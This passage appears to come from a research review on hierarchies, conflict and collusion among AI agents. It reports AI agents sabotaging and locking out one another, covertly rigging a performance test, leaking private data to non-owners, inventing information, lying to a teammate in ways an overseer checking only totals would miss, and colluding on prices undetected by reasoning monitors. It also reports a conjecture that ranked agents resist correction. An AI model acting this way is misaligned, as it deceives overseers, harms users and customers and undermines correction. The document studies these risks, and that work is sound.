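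A better experiment would vary labels and incentives separately. Two copies of a current model could repeatedly play the version of Chicken described earlier, in which an agent facing an insistent opponent loses 2 if it yields and 10 if it also insists. In half the groups, the researchers would reduce the cost of a crash from 10 to 1. Insisting would then always pay more in any single round, whatever the other agent did. Some pairs would have the labels "senior" and "junior", and others would have no labels. The explanations make different predictions in two of the four cases:

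| Cost of a crash | Labels | If agents imitate human ranks | If agents respond to incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Senior, junior | The junior yields | One agent yields, perhaps using the labels to decide which |
| 10 | None | No lasting order | One agent yields, and chance decides which |
| 1 | Senior, junior | The junior still yields | Neither agent yields more than the other |
| 1 | None | No lasting order | No lasting order |

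Agents could also take turns, so the researchers would need to record the sequence of winners as well as the totals. They could give another group meaningless labels, such as "blue" and "green", to test whether agents merely need a way to break ties. If these labels produced as firm an order as "senior" and "junior", the meaning of the labels would not explain the order.

Experimenters could separate imitation from obedience by putting the rank label in the operator's prompt for some pairs of agents and only in the other agent's messages for the rest. An agent that yields only when the operator assigns the rank is probably following instructions. If it also yields whenever another agent claims to be senior, any agent could gain priority by giving itself a title.

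## Agents sharing real machines and accounts

In the games described so far, agents could compete only through the moves that researchers gave them. An agent with an account on a real computer has more options, including shutting other agents out. In 2026, several research groups observed agents with this kind of access, and one group deliberately gave the agents something to compete over.

### Three agents and one codebase

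Anthropic published the conflict experiment in August 2026, after seeing similar behaviour in real use. Each run involved three copies of one model, each on its own virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer). A fourth machine held an application's server code, written in Python. Each agent had instructions to rewrite this code in a different language, such as Rust, Go or TypeScript, and none knew at first that the others existed. Each model had 120 runs, each lasting four hours.

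With every model, the agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own, and some disguised what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. A conflict ended by *force* if one agent shut the others out, by *passivity* if all but one gave up, and by *truce* if all three agreed to stop or found another way to settle the matter. The remaining conflicts were *unsettled*.

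Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Most conflicts between agents running Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 ended within two hours, and 98% of the Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce. In many of the truces, agents apologised in notes to one another, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

The 98% figure makes Mythos 5 look more peaceful than it was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent first locked the others out, then reversed this and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these runs as truces, although an agent that has just shown it can exclude the others is well placed to set the terms. The share of runs in which any agent used force at any point would better measure how dangerous the conflicts were, but the article does not include it.

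The models may have behaved differently because they interpreted their instructions as including different goals. If an agent cares only about installing its own language, backing down is as bad as a stalemate, so it has no reason to yield. If it also cares whether the application works, a stalemate is worse than yielding, and the conflict becomes a game of Chicken. In its written reasoning, one Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out and weighed its worry about harming "real colleagues" against the risk of an endless conflict that would make the application unusable.

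None of these endings amounts to a dominance hierarchy. An agent locked out by another is not yielding to it. Passivity is closer to yielding, but each run contained only one conflict, too few to show a regular pattern. To test whether ranks form, researchers could give the same three agents a second incompatible task, let them remember the first, and see whether the previous losers back down sooner.

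### Tournaments

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by devising their own priority rule. They held a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language, and the winner kept the codebase.

In Anthropic's example, the Rust agent expected to win a performance test. It looked for measures that would seem neutral to the other agents but would probably favour Rust, and in its reasoning it warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The Go and TypeScript agents lost, accepted the result and gave up on what their users had asked for.

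An agent cannot win a tournament by falsely claiming that its program is fast, but it can influence the choice of test. Suppose the Rust version answers requests fastest, the Go version is quickest to build, and the TypeScript version fits best with the company's web pages. Each agent has a test it would win, so choosing the test amounts to choosing the winner. Picking one of the three tests at random would just be a lottery for the codebase, which the agents could hold without writing the program three times.

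A good test would measure what the application's owner needs, which only the owner can say. Speed may matter much less than whether the company's programmers can read the code. The tournament therefore decided which agent would yield but didn't show which language the owner should have, and the losing agents' users had no say in it.

The losers obeyed even though nobody enforced the result, and Anthropic mentions nothing that would have stopped them from resuming the fight. A person who shared Anthropic's article on the forum LessWrong could not tell whether this cooperation was purely emergent or whether the company had trained for it. The answer affects how far the finding extends, because agents trained to honour such agreements may not do so with a rival that was trained differently.

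### What the set-up made likely

The experiment's design favoured conflict, partly because the three goals were incompatible and no queue or schedule could have satisfied them all. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents searched 15 software projects for security flaws and shared their findings on a forum. There was plenty of work to divide, and the agents specialised in different kinds of flaw. The company reports no sabotage in that experiment.

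The agents in the migration experiment also had broad permissions. If none of them had been able to change another's access, many of the conflicts could not have ended by force, though they might have dragged on. Nobody told the agents about each other, so each saw its work disappear without explanation. One sentence in the instructions saying that two other agents had been given different target languages might have prevented much of the hostility, but Anthropic does not report testing this.

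Using identical models could have made things better or worse, because copies tend to act alike. In one early trial of the game-building task, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their branch of the code the same name. Three copies may therefore all escalate at once, but a proposal that appeals to one may also appeal to the others. Similarity did not help in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The agents could talk to each other, but they all adopted the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which lowered their scores.

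The outcome rates therefore apply to three copies of a model in a deliberately difficult situation. They do not measure how often agents in ordinary use face such a situation, and Anthropic gives no figure for the real cases that inspired the experiment.

### Whose requests agents obey

When several people can give an agent instructions, it also needs a way to decide whose instructions come first. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues observed six agents for two weeks in February 2026. Four ran Kimi K2.5 and two ran Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory, an email account and access to a group chat. Each also had an owner, who had set it up and could change its permissions. Twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, and many tried to make the agents misbehave.

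The agents did most of what non-owners asked unless a request looked obviously harmful. They ran commands, moved files and disclosed private messages, even when this did nothing for the owner. One agent gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person. But the agents sometimes protected their owners. One of the Claude agents treated a researcher's request to arrange a meeting with its owner as suspicious and refused.

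Owners had more influence over their agents when they joined the conversation themselves. One agent had published researchers' names without their consent, and when one of the researchers pressed it to make amends, it spent more than an hour promising to leave the chat server. Its owner then wrote that the server belonged to the agent, and the agent immediately agreed to stay. But in another case, an agent mistook an impostor for its owner, deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative control.

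These cases suggest that the agents ranked their owners above other people, but that the ranking had little effect unless an owner was there to object. Otherwise, the agents tended to serve whoever was talking to them. The priority is partly over resources, because the owner pays for the tokens an agent uses on strangers.

The study reveals much less about ranks between agents. Each agent had its own machine, and in the cases that Shapira and colleagues describe in detail, agents did not have to compete for anything. One agent taught another to download research papers, and two others exchanged messages for about an hour and designed a procedure for working together. At least once, an agent clearly refused to follow another's lead. The agent that had promised to leave the server would not delete its whole memory file, even when another agent argued that losing its memory would not be the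 same as dying.

Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not try to estimate how common they were. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the researchers let untrusted people contact the agents directly, against the software's guidance. The two Claude agents also had a different owner and chat server from the Kimi agents, so the study is not a fair comparison of the models.

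### Attention on Moltbook

Far more agents interact on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026, where they post, comment and upvote each other's contributions. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, studied its first 12 days and found that 1% of accounts received 97% of the upvotes. They measured inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one member of a large group has everything. It was 0.601 for posts written and 0.992 for upvotes received. The fairness score for the dining philosophers' meals is one minus this coefficient, so upvotes on Moltbook would score 0.008.

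Attention was less extremely concentrated by other measures. *MoltGraph* (2026), which covers 30 days, found that the top 1% of agents accounted for 29% of engagement. The same share of agents held 46% to 65% of the positions on the shortest paths between other members of the network. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. Attention was clearly unequal, but the degree depends greatly on whether researchers count votes, replies or connections.

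In Price and colleagues' data, the first quarter of agents to post received an average of 1,692 upvotes each, compared with 1.9 for the last quarter. The medians were 21 and 1. This resembles the snowball model, in which early wins make later ones more likely. But late arrivals had less time to collect votes, and the site may have promoted some early accounts, so Price and colleagues do not claim that early success caused later success.

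The vote counts may also be unreliable. One post had 886,840 upvotes, although only 15,083 accounts in the data had posted or commented. Most of those votes must have come from accounts the researchers could not observe, or from accounts that voted more than once. The researchers also could not verify that agents, rather than people, ran the accounts.

A hierarchy also has to last. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) ranked agents by influence separately for each day, giving more weight to comments from influential agents, and found that the top agents kept changing. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which did not agree with each other.

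Both findings can be true. Suppose a different agent gets 1,000 upvotes each day while every other agent gets one. Attention is then extremely unequal every day, but no agent stays on top. If the site has thousands of agents, total upvotes will still be very unequal after ten days, with ten agents far ahead of the rest. A ranking by total upvotes can therefore look like evidence of a stable elite even when each leading agent had only one successful day.

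The evidence against a lasting hierarchy is limited too. Li and colleagues' data end on 8 February, when Moltbook was less than two weeks old and the number of agents active in a day had grown from 19 to as many as 23,262. Some turnover at the top is expected during such growth. Their data do seem more complete than Price and colleagues', with 290,251 posts from the same 12 days compared with 20,040. The smaller sample may overrepresent some kinds of account.

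### Attention is not control

Even a stable elite on Moltbook would not necessarily control anything that other agents need. If one agent gets a thousand upvotes, the others can still post. They have not given way to it, as one robot does to another at a doorway, and may not even have noticed it.

Votes also seem to have had little effect on what agents did. Li and colleagues found that agents did not make their later posts more like their popular ones. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 days of activity and found that 97.3% of comments received no upvotes. Of 6.7 million comments, only 1,084 received a downvote. More than nine in ten agents that started discussions never returned to them, so two agents had little opportunity to develop a habit of one yielding to the other.

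The platform's operators had much more control. Agents typically fetched a list of instructions from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carried it out. When the operators limited how often agents could post, behaviour changed at once. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect until the operators made it an explicit step in the list. Zerhoudi and colleagues also mention special restrictions on new agents, a ranking that the operators imposed and that affects who can use the site.

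*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (Auber, 2026) describes a small experiment in which attention did influence behaviour. Language-model agents each controlled one square of a shared picture and could see the whole picture. With no further constraints, 25 agents drew elaborate designs of their own and largely failed to coordinate. In a later phase, the agents also predicted how the picture would change, and all of them could see how accurate each had been. They then preferred to imitate the best predictors, which reinforced those agents' standing.

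Auber argues that such hierarchies are unavoidable among agents that predict one another. The experiment is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the ranks became clear only after the researcher published a ranking. It is better evidence that a visible scoreboard can concentrate attention. That attention is closer to prestige than to dominance, and the most imitated agent could still draw only on its own square.

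### Leaders in the AI Village

AI Digest's AI Village has run a small group of agents every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer and internet access, and they all share a group chat, according to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* The organisers set a new goal every few weeks. The agents keep their memories and work together for months, so habits of yielding have far more time to develop than on Moltbook.

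In January 2026, the organisers told the agents to elect a leader, who would choose the week's goal. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week's goal!*, a summary written by a language model, reports that three candidates tied with nine votes each. DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff 7–1 and chose to make an interactive story. A few days later, it won another election 9–0, including its opponent's vote.

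The organisers later asked a group of agents to train a leader of their own. According to AI Village's *AIs finetune their own leader*, the agents first chose a model too small to do the job. At the organisers' suggestion, they switched to Kimi K2.6 and trained it on just 22 examples of how a leader should talk. The new leader decided that the group would build a dashboard of statistics about the Village, and directed the work for 20 hours over five days. The other agents could have voted it out at any time but never did, and they praised it to the end.

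The organisers suggest that the agents' tendency to seek consensus kept the leader in place, and that its constant orders left the others no time to reflect. The agents may also have just been following instructions, since the organisers had told them to follow a leader. The leader banned pausing, but according to AI Digest's summary of that week, which is also machine-written, Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly paused anyway. When the leader ran out of credits one afternoon, the others kept checking the work until the organisers restored its credits.

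These leaders had authority over what the group worked on, but each agent had its own computer, so there is little evidence about which agent would have gone first if they had needed to share one. Tekofsky also cautions that the Village shows what can happen and is not a controlled experiment. It has only one copy of each model, with one set of memories, so another run might turn out quite differently.

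An agent in the Village could have a lot of influence without holding any office. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people while the agents were planning an event. Every other agent came to believe the list existed, and the group wasted more than eight hours on it. The organisers removed o3 after it had spread false information for months.

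## Whether priority orders make collusion easier

The agents in the AI Village followed their leader towards a goal that the organisers had allowed. But agents could also use a leader or an agreed order to collude, benefiting themselves at someone else's expense. Whether an order makes collusion easier depends partly on how the agents use the order.

### Following, trading and excluding

Suppose three agents are waiting to use one processor. A is first with a job that takes 1 minute, B is second, and C is last with a job that takes 60 minutes. If all three wait their turn, A benefits from going first, but nobody is colluding.

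If A swaps places with C, which promises to return the favour, B waits 60 minutes instead of 1. If C's job also took 1 minute, the swap would not delay B. Trading places is therefore collusion only when it harms someone outside the trade or undermines the system's purpose.

A and C could go further and promote each other whenever B is about to reach the front, so that B never runs. The alliance in Huang and colleagues' GPU queue excluded an agent in a similar way.

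### When collusion can last

Agents that collude usually have a reason to cheat on each other. Two sellers who both charge a high price share the customers, but either could win all of them by charging slightly less. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, explain that collusion lasts only if the gain from cheating once is no greater than the loss from later punishment. If cheating gains an agent *G* once, and punishment then costs it *L* in every later round, the condition is

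$$G \le \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}\,L$$

where *δ* is what a profit of 1 in the next round is worth to the agent now.

Suppose two colluding sellers split a profit of 10 equally each round. If one undercuts the other, it makes 10 once, a gain of 5. The two then compete until neither makes a profit, so the seller that undercut loses 5 in every later round. If the discount factor *δ* is 0.6, those losses are worth 7.5 today, which is more than the gain, so undercutting is not profitable. If *δ* is 0.4, they are worth 3.3, and undercutting is profitable. The threshold between the two cases is 0.5. With *n* equal sellers it is 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three sellers and 0.9 for ten.

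Collusion is also harder to sustain when agents are less likely to meet again. If *δ* would otherwise be 0.9, but there is a 50% chance after each round that the agents will never meet again, its effective value is 0.45 and two sellers can't sustain collusion. Agents that share a queue for months therefore have more reason to collude than agents that run for an hour.

The condition identifies only when collusion could last. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that economic theory explains little about how firms settle on one collusive arrangement out of many. A known priority order might help with that.

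### What a known order could add

Sellers who can't talk to each other have to guess who will raise the price first. *A Theory of Tacit Collusion* (Harrington, 2011) models firms that all know they should match a price rise, but not who should lead or at what price. They end up charging less than the best price they could have sustained. A known priority order could at least settle who leads.

A leader that sets its price before the others is also easier to punish, because they can respond to a cut at once. That leaves it little to gain from cheating. Mouraviev and Rey (2011), in *Collusion and leadership*, find that this can make perfect collusion possible in markets where it would otherwise collapse. But *Does cartel leadership facilitate collusion?* finds that leadership makes collusion harder to sustain when firms set prices for differentiated products.

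Real cartels have often had leaders. *Leader-Driven Collusion* (Ortner, 2026) cites the lysine price-fixing cartel, whose meetings were organised with the help of executives at ADM, then the largest US producer. *Oligopolistic Price Leadership and Mergers* (Miller, Sheu and Weinberg, 2019) estimates that price leadership accounted for 6% of the price of beer in the United States and cost consumers nearly four times as much as the brewers gained.

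Agents can also collude by using a priority order to take turns. Suppose two agents bid in every round for a slot worth 10 to each of them. If they compete, each bids close to 10 and the winner gains almost nothing. They gain more by taking turns, with one staying out each round so the other can win with a bid near zero. When the winner pays its own bid, the agent staying out could cheat by bidding slightly more and winning the slot for almost nothing. It would then lose its future turns, so the arrangement lasts only if the discount factor *δ* is at least about 0.62.

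A *second-price auction*, like the one for Arbitrum's fast lane, removes even this temptation, because the winner pays only the second-highest bid. The agent whose turn it is bids 10 and pays nothing, because nobody else bids. A cheat would have to bid more than 10 and then pay 10, gaining nothing, so the rota is stable even if neither agent cares about the future. *Coordinated Dynamic Bidding in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Budgets* (2023) proves that for any joint strategy used by a group of bidders with limited budgets, there is another in which at most one member bids in each round, as in the rota, and every member does at least as well.

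A rota also makes cheating obvious, because if A wins when everyone knows it is B's turn, A has broken the arrangement. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, note that bidders can sustain such a rota even if they learn only who won each auction, not what anyone bid.

### Why a ranking can get in the way

Economists generally expect unequal firms to find collusion harder. A firm with a small share of the profits has more to gain by taking the whole market and less to lose if collusion ends. Ivaldi and colleagues show that a firm with a share *s* will cooperate only if *δ* is at least 1 − *s*. An agent that gets a tenth of the profits therefore needs a *δ* of at least 0.9, and one that gets nothing has no reason to cooperate.

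Stronger firms are harder to hold to an agreement because they lose less from punishment. Suppose two firms can sell a total of 2 units per round at up to 10 each, and one firm's cost is 4 per unit while the other's is 5. If they share sales equally at a price of 10, the low-cost firm makes 6 per round. If it undercuts its rival, it makes about 12 in that round, then about 2 per round in the price war that follows, by charging just under 5. The lowest *δ* at which it will keep to the agreement therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Giving it a larger share of sales helps, but even the best split requires a *δ* of about 0.55.

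Collusion can still survive when shares are very unequal. In the arrangement that Ortner finds best for a leader, each follower eventually gets a share of 1 − *δ*, the least that will keep it from cheating. With four firms and a *δ* of 0.9, each of the three followers gets 10% and the leader gets 70%. Before that, the leader serves the whole market for a few rounds while prices gradually rise, and the followers accept this because they will get their shares later.

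A rota therefore seems a better tool for collusion than a fixed ranking, since it coordinates the agents without making them unequal. A fixed ranking also determines who goes first, but it gives low-ranked agents less reason to cooperate and may leave them unable to punish those at the top. A fixed ranking would be most useful to a few high-ranked agents that want to exclude the rest.

### Pricing experiments

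In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues had pairs of simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. According to Lee's *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, punish a rival that cut its price and then return to the high price. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish and colleagues put GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market. The agents also kept prices high without communicating, and seemingly minor changes to the prompt affected how high the prices were.

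Some evidence also comes from real markets, although it involves older software. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the competitors adopted pricing algorithms.

Language-model agents can collude quickly if they can talk to each other. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game, with identical costs and instructions to maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by round 3. In the first round, one agent offered to "coordinate who covers which niches", which would divide the market as well as fix its prices.

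Without the channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny using a public list. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching alone doesn't establish it, because sellers of the same product also end up with equal prices when they compete hard. The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had reported how far the prices were above cost.

Huang and colleagues had three agents sell identical goods that cost 10 each, over ten rounds. They counted a run as collusive if prices tended to rise or stayed at 15 or more. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none when the prompt also advised valuing long-term returns, and in three when it added a patient personality. With so few runs, these differences could easily be due to chance. They call the behaviour tacit collusion, but the sellers could send messages to one another in every round.

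Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested inequality more directly. Their sellers were versions of DeepSeek-R1, with ten runs in each condition:

| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Only one can see the other's past prices | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
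| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Unequal patience and unequal information both weakened collusion, as the theory predicts. The agent that could not see its rival's prices kept its own price steady and ignored attempts to raise prices together, which fits the idea that colluders need to know who has cheated. Unequal model size made almost no difference to the final price, but the agents took more than twice as long to settle.

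Keppo and colleagues attribute the last result to the larger model leading and the smaller one following. In the run they describe in detail, the larger model changed its price less often and wrote repeatedly about avoiding a price war. However, the smaller model charged more on average for most of that run, and the larger one eventually undercut it. The larger model was certainly steadier, but it is less clear that it led.

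Lee's experiment shows that leading can be a disadvantage. Four cheap models from different companies competed in four-seller markets, in various combinations, with 20 runs of 200 rounds for each combination. Gemini always opened at the highest price, and markets tended to settle at higher prices when two of the sellers were Gemini. Yet in a market with two Gemini and two DeepSeek agents, Gemini settled at an average price of 1.85 and DeepSeek at 1.79. By charging slightly less, the DeepSeek agents earned 87% of the extra profit they would have made in a perfect cartel, compared with 59% for the Gemini agents.

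Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and Gemini more than GPT. This ranking is strict and has no cycles, but it is based on profits and does not involve one agent yielding to another. Lee reports the same ranking when all four models competed at once, although Claude came slightly ahead of DeepSeek there.

The agents also punished each other surprisingly little. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini agent that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time. High prices may therefore have lasted because the agents stuck with whatever seemed to work, rather than because the threat of retaliation deterred undercutting.

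*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that automatically improved prompts made collusion on high prices more stable, including in markets that the agents had not encountered before. The prompts relied partly on keeping steady discounts relative to other sellers and avoiding ties, which is close to keeping a fixed order of prices.

### From prices to queues

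Agents that hold back in a queue may benefit everyone, whereas sellers that hold back from competing take money from their customers. When Anthropic's agents flooded the job queue, an agreement to send fewer requests would have helped the operator as well as the agents.

The pricing results should apply best to auctions for priority, because the agents pay someone outside the group. If two agents each value a slot at 10 and take turns instead of competing, the operator's income falls from almost 10 per round to its minimum price. Arbitrum's income fell when its two main bidders largely stopped competing, though nobody has shown that they agreed to.

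When priority is free, colluding agents can gain only by taking capacity from others, and how much they gain depends on how many agents share it. If three agents share 30 slots a day equally, two of them can raise their shares from 10 to 15 by shutting out the third. If 30 agents share the same slots, two that shut out one other agent gain only half a slot each. To gain much more, they would have to exclude many more agents, and someone would be more likely to notice.

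None of these experiments assigned ranks to agents and then measured whether they colluded more. Lee assigned the models to positions at random, and any leadership came from the models' own opening prices. Keppo and colleagues varied model size, which changes an agent's abilities as well as its role. Huang and colleagues did not vary the starting order in their GPU queue.

The missing comparison would be fairly simple to run. The same agents could bid repeatedly for a slot with no published priority order, a fixed one, or a rotating one. The order would have no effect on who wins the auction. If bids fell most with the rotating order, that would suggest that agents use an order mainly to take turns winning. Adding a new agent halfway through would test whether they also use it to keep others out.

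### Remedies that researchers have tested

Changing the allocation rule can have a large effect, but not always the expected one. Banchio and Skrzypacz had two simple learning programs bid repeatedly for an item worth 1 to each. When the winner paid its own bid, bids fell to an average of 0.24. When the winner paid the other program's bid (a second-price auction), the programs bid competitively, even though taking turns to win is easier to sustain there in theory. They could not take turns because they had no memory of who had won before. Language-model agents often have that memory, so a switch to second-price auctions might help them collude.

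In auctions where winners paid their own bids, telling the bidding programs the lowest bid that would have won also made them compete. Among Keppo and colleagues' sellers, however, giving one agent less information weakened collusion. Whether an operator should publish more or less therefore depends on what the information is and how the agents use it.

A fee on favours may not be enough. In the GPU queue, the fee ended the exchange of favours early but did not help the excluded agent, because the rule excluding it did not change.

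The strongest evidence is for monitoring with penalties. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents decided how much of several products to make. Such agents often collude by dividing the products between them. In one condition, a program checked each round's results against fixed thresholds and could issue public warnings, fine a firm between 35% and 100% of its profits for the round, or suspend it. The program also kept a permanent log of its decisions.

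Severe collusion occurred in 50% of the 90 runs without any rules, in 44% with a written ban in the prompt, and in 5.6% with monitoring and penalties. The program issued 427 fines and 12 suspensions, so the agents did not simply obey the rules once they had read them. The program also penalised the same kinds of specialisation and concentration that the researchers used to measure collusion, so agents might have learned to avoid those signs while still limiting competition. Total profits fell by only 16%, and the fines may account for part of that. The comparison tested all the measures together, so it does not show how much the public notices or the log contributed.

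The evidence on whether written bans reduce collusion is contradictory. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, two patient sellers went from charging 57% above the competitive level to 29% below it. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, a ban made collusion among GPT-5 Mini agents worse on average. The markets and the wording of the bans differed, so an operator would have to test a ban on its own system before relying on it.

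Reading agents' reasoning is not enough to detect collusion either. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) tested nine models and found that the one whose reasoning most faithfully reflected how it set prices still charged more than the competitive level. An agent that never thinks of its pricing as collusion can explain each decision honestly without mentioning it.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) considers how to adapt other remedies, such as leniency for cartel members that confess. Any penalty works poorly if an agent can restart under a new name, because a suspension then has little effect on it.

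### When there is no agreement to find

Collusion under competition law generally involves an agreement or a "concerted practice", as Oxera's *Package deal* explains. Firms that independently recognise that high prices benefit them all may have neither. Ivaldi and colleagues therefore warn that what economists call tacit collusion need not be collusion in the legal sense.

Collusion by software also raises the problem of intent. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) argues that it may be impossible to attribute intent to an agent in the traditional way. Records sometimes still contain evidence of intent. In Vending-Bench, a simulated business test, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its rivals and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked". Agents that only watch a public price list leave no such proposal in the records.

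It can also be hard for a regulator to decide which firm to hold responsible. In Lee's markets, the firm that led prices up gained the least among the three models that colluded, while the firm that gained the most had simply charged a little less than its rivals.

Unlike a court, the operator of a shared server can act without proving that anyone agreed to anything. It can ban agents from swapping places, or redraw the order at random before each round. But a ban would also prevent harmless swaps, including those that let an urgent job through without delaying anyone else.

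## What ranks among agents do to human oversight

An operator must first know the agents' order to ban swaps on a shared server or redraw the order before each round. A ranking among the agents could make oversight easier or harder, and researchers have so far argued about this more than they have tested it.

### Fewer clashes and one agent to question

Two agents with a settled order do not crash in the game of Chicken, so their operator has fewer accidents to investigate. Turn-taking prevents crashes just as well, so avoiding crashes is a reason to have some order, but not necessarily a hierarchy.

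A system can also have problems when its agents don't visibly conflict. In Anthropic's experiment, three agents with incompatible instructions fought over one codebase, which would have alerted any operator who was watching. If two of the agents had yielded out of habit, the server would have run smoothly while two users waited for work that would never arrive. An operator should therefore track how long each agent waits, as well as how often agents conflict.

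A hierarchy may also give people one agent to question, which works best if that agent assigned the work itself. In an emergent order, the top agent may know very little. Each of Rachum and colleagues' six learning agents had learned only how to treat the other five, so none of them held the whole ranking. An operator would learn more about the ranking from an agent in the middle than from the one at the top. Six agents can be strictly ranked in 720 ways. Knowing that the top agent insists against everyone leaves 120 of these, while knowing that the third-place agent yields to two particular opponents and insists against the other three leaves only 12.

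The operator could get the complete ranking by giving each agent's network every opponent's number in turn and recording how often it insists. Language-model agents are harder to test this way because they may react to a long history of encounters, not just a name.

An agent that others depend on for information may also give them false information. Huang and colleagues simulated two drones that explored a grid for a coordinator. In each round, the coordinator sent a list of four squares only to the first drone, which knew what every square was worth and had to pass the details on. Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own score second. Across eight runs, the first drone gave the wrong value for 72 of 128 squares.

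In one round, the first drone told the second that a square worth 2 was worth nothing and that a square worth 1 was worth 2. The second drone took the square worth 1, and the first kept the better one. Over the four rounds of that run, the first drone scored 8 and the second scored 4. The team still got the highest possible score every time, so an overseer who checked only the total would have found nothing wrong. Comparing the coordinator's list with the message the second drone received would have exposed the lie.

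Stopping the top agent may not stop the rest. When the AI Village's leader ran out of credits, the other agents kept checking the project.

Ranks might also make agents' behaviour more familiar to people. Rachum and colleagues suggest that if agents built on large models had to balance rivalries within the group against outside pressure for results, operators might recognise their own way of making decisions and find the agents easier to interpret and correct. This is a hypothesis about future agents; the learning agents in the Chicken experiment had no shared task, and nobody tested whether people could interpret or correct them.

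Rachum and colleagues also cite a finding by Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues that people considered agents with an explicit hierarchy more fluent and trustworthy. But people may trust an agent that they cannot correct, and the designers of that hierarchy already knew what it was. Barkett reviews research showing that people judge each other's competence and power within seconds, and that members of a group largely agree on who ranks where. An operator who judges agents this way from a log of their activity could easily mistake the agent that makes the most requests for the leader.

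### Unrecorded orders and mistakes at the top

Suppose a hospital's billing agent and its bed-allocation agent share a database that handles one large request at a time. If the billing agent comes to insist and the bed-allocation agent to yield, invoices go out before patients get beds, which no manager would have chosen. This order does not appear in any settings file, so to find it the operator needs a record of which agent yielded to which. Ten agents form 45 pairs, so even 1,000 recorded encounters average only about 22 per pair. The operator also needs to know how urgent each job was, because an agent that yields only to urgent jobs is behaving sensibly.

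A mistake by an agent that others defer to can spread through the whole group. In Huang and colleagues' medical cases, describing one clinician as highly experienced changed the final plan from right to wrong every time.

However, groups without a leader can fail in a similar way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. Facts known to all four agents favoured the wrong option, while facts known to only one agent decisively supported the right one. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. Agents in the groups kept their own facts to themselves or did not press them once the group had started to agree.

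Removing the leader would therefore not be enough to prevent such errors. An overseer who reads only the group's final answer will miss the agent that had the decisive fact, whether or not the group has ranks. Huang and colleagues suggest requiring a minority report, which would keep the losing side's evidence on record.

Barkett raises the more worrying possibility that models conscious of their status may resist interventions that threaten it. Barkett argues this by analogy with other AI systems that pursued goals their designers did not intend, but did not test it. The models in the film-rating experiment never met twice, so they had no standing to defend. The closest result is that GPT-4.1-nano deferred less to a copy of itself when it was labeled "senior" than when both copies had equal labels. A high rank may therefore make an agent harder for another agent to correct, but the partner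 in these trials was not an overseer.

An agent that doesn't care about status could also resist losing its place, because a lower place would delay its task. To tell these motives apart, researchers could let a hierarchy form and then have the operator ask the top and bottom agents to give up one turn each. If the top agent refused more often even though the turn was worth the same to both, that would support Barkett's concern.

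### Replacing agents and overruling their agreements

Replacing the agent at the top of a harmful hierarchy would probably change very little. In Rachum and colleagues' simulations, much of the old order survived the replacement of four agents out of six. If only one agent were replaced, ten of the fifteen pairs of agents would not involve the newcomer.

The newcomers in those simulations took over their predecessors' numbers. If an operator gives a replacement agent the old agent's account name, the replacement might likewise inherit the old agent's rank. A new name should prevent this, although the newcomer might then clash with the others until they settle on its place. Language-model agents could also pass on an order through shared notes or long-term memory, which the operator would have to check and perhaps clear. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have tested this with language-model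 agents.

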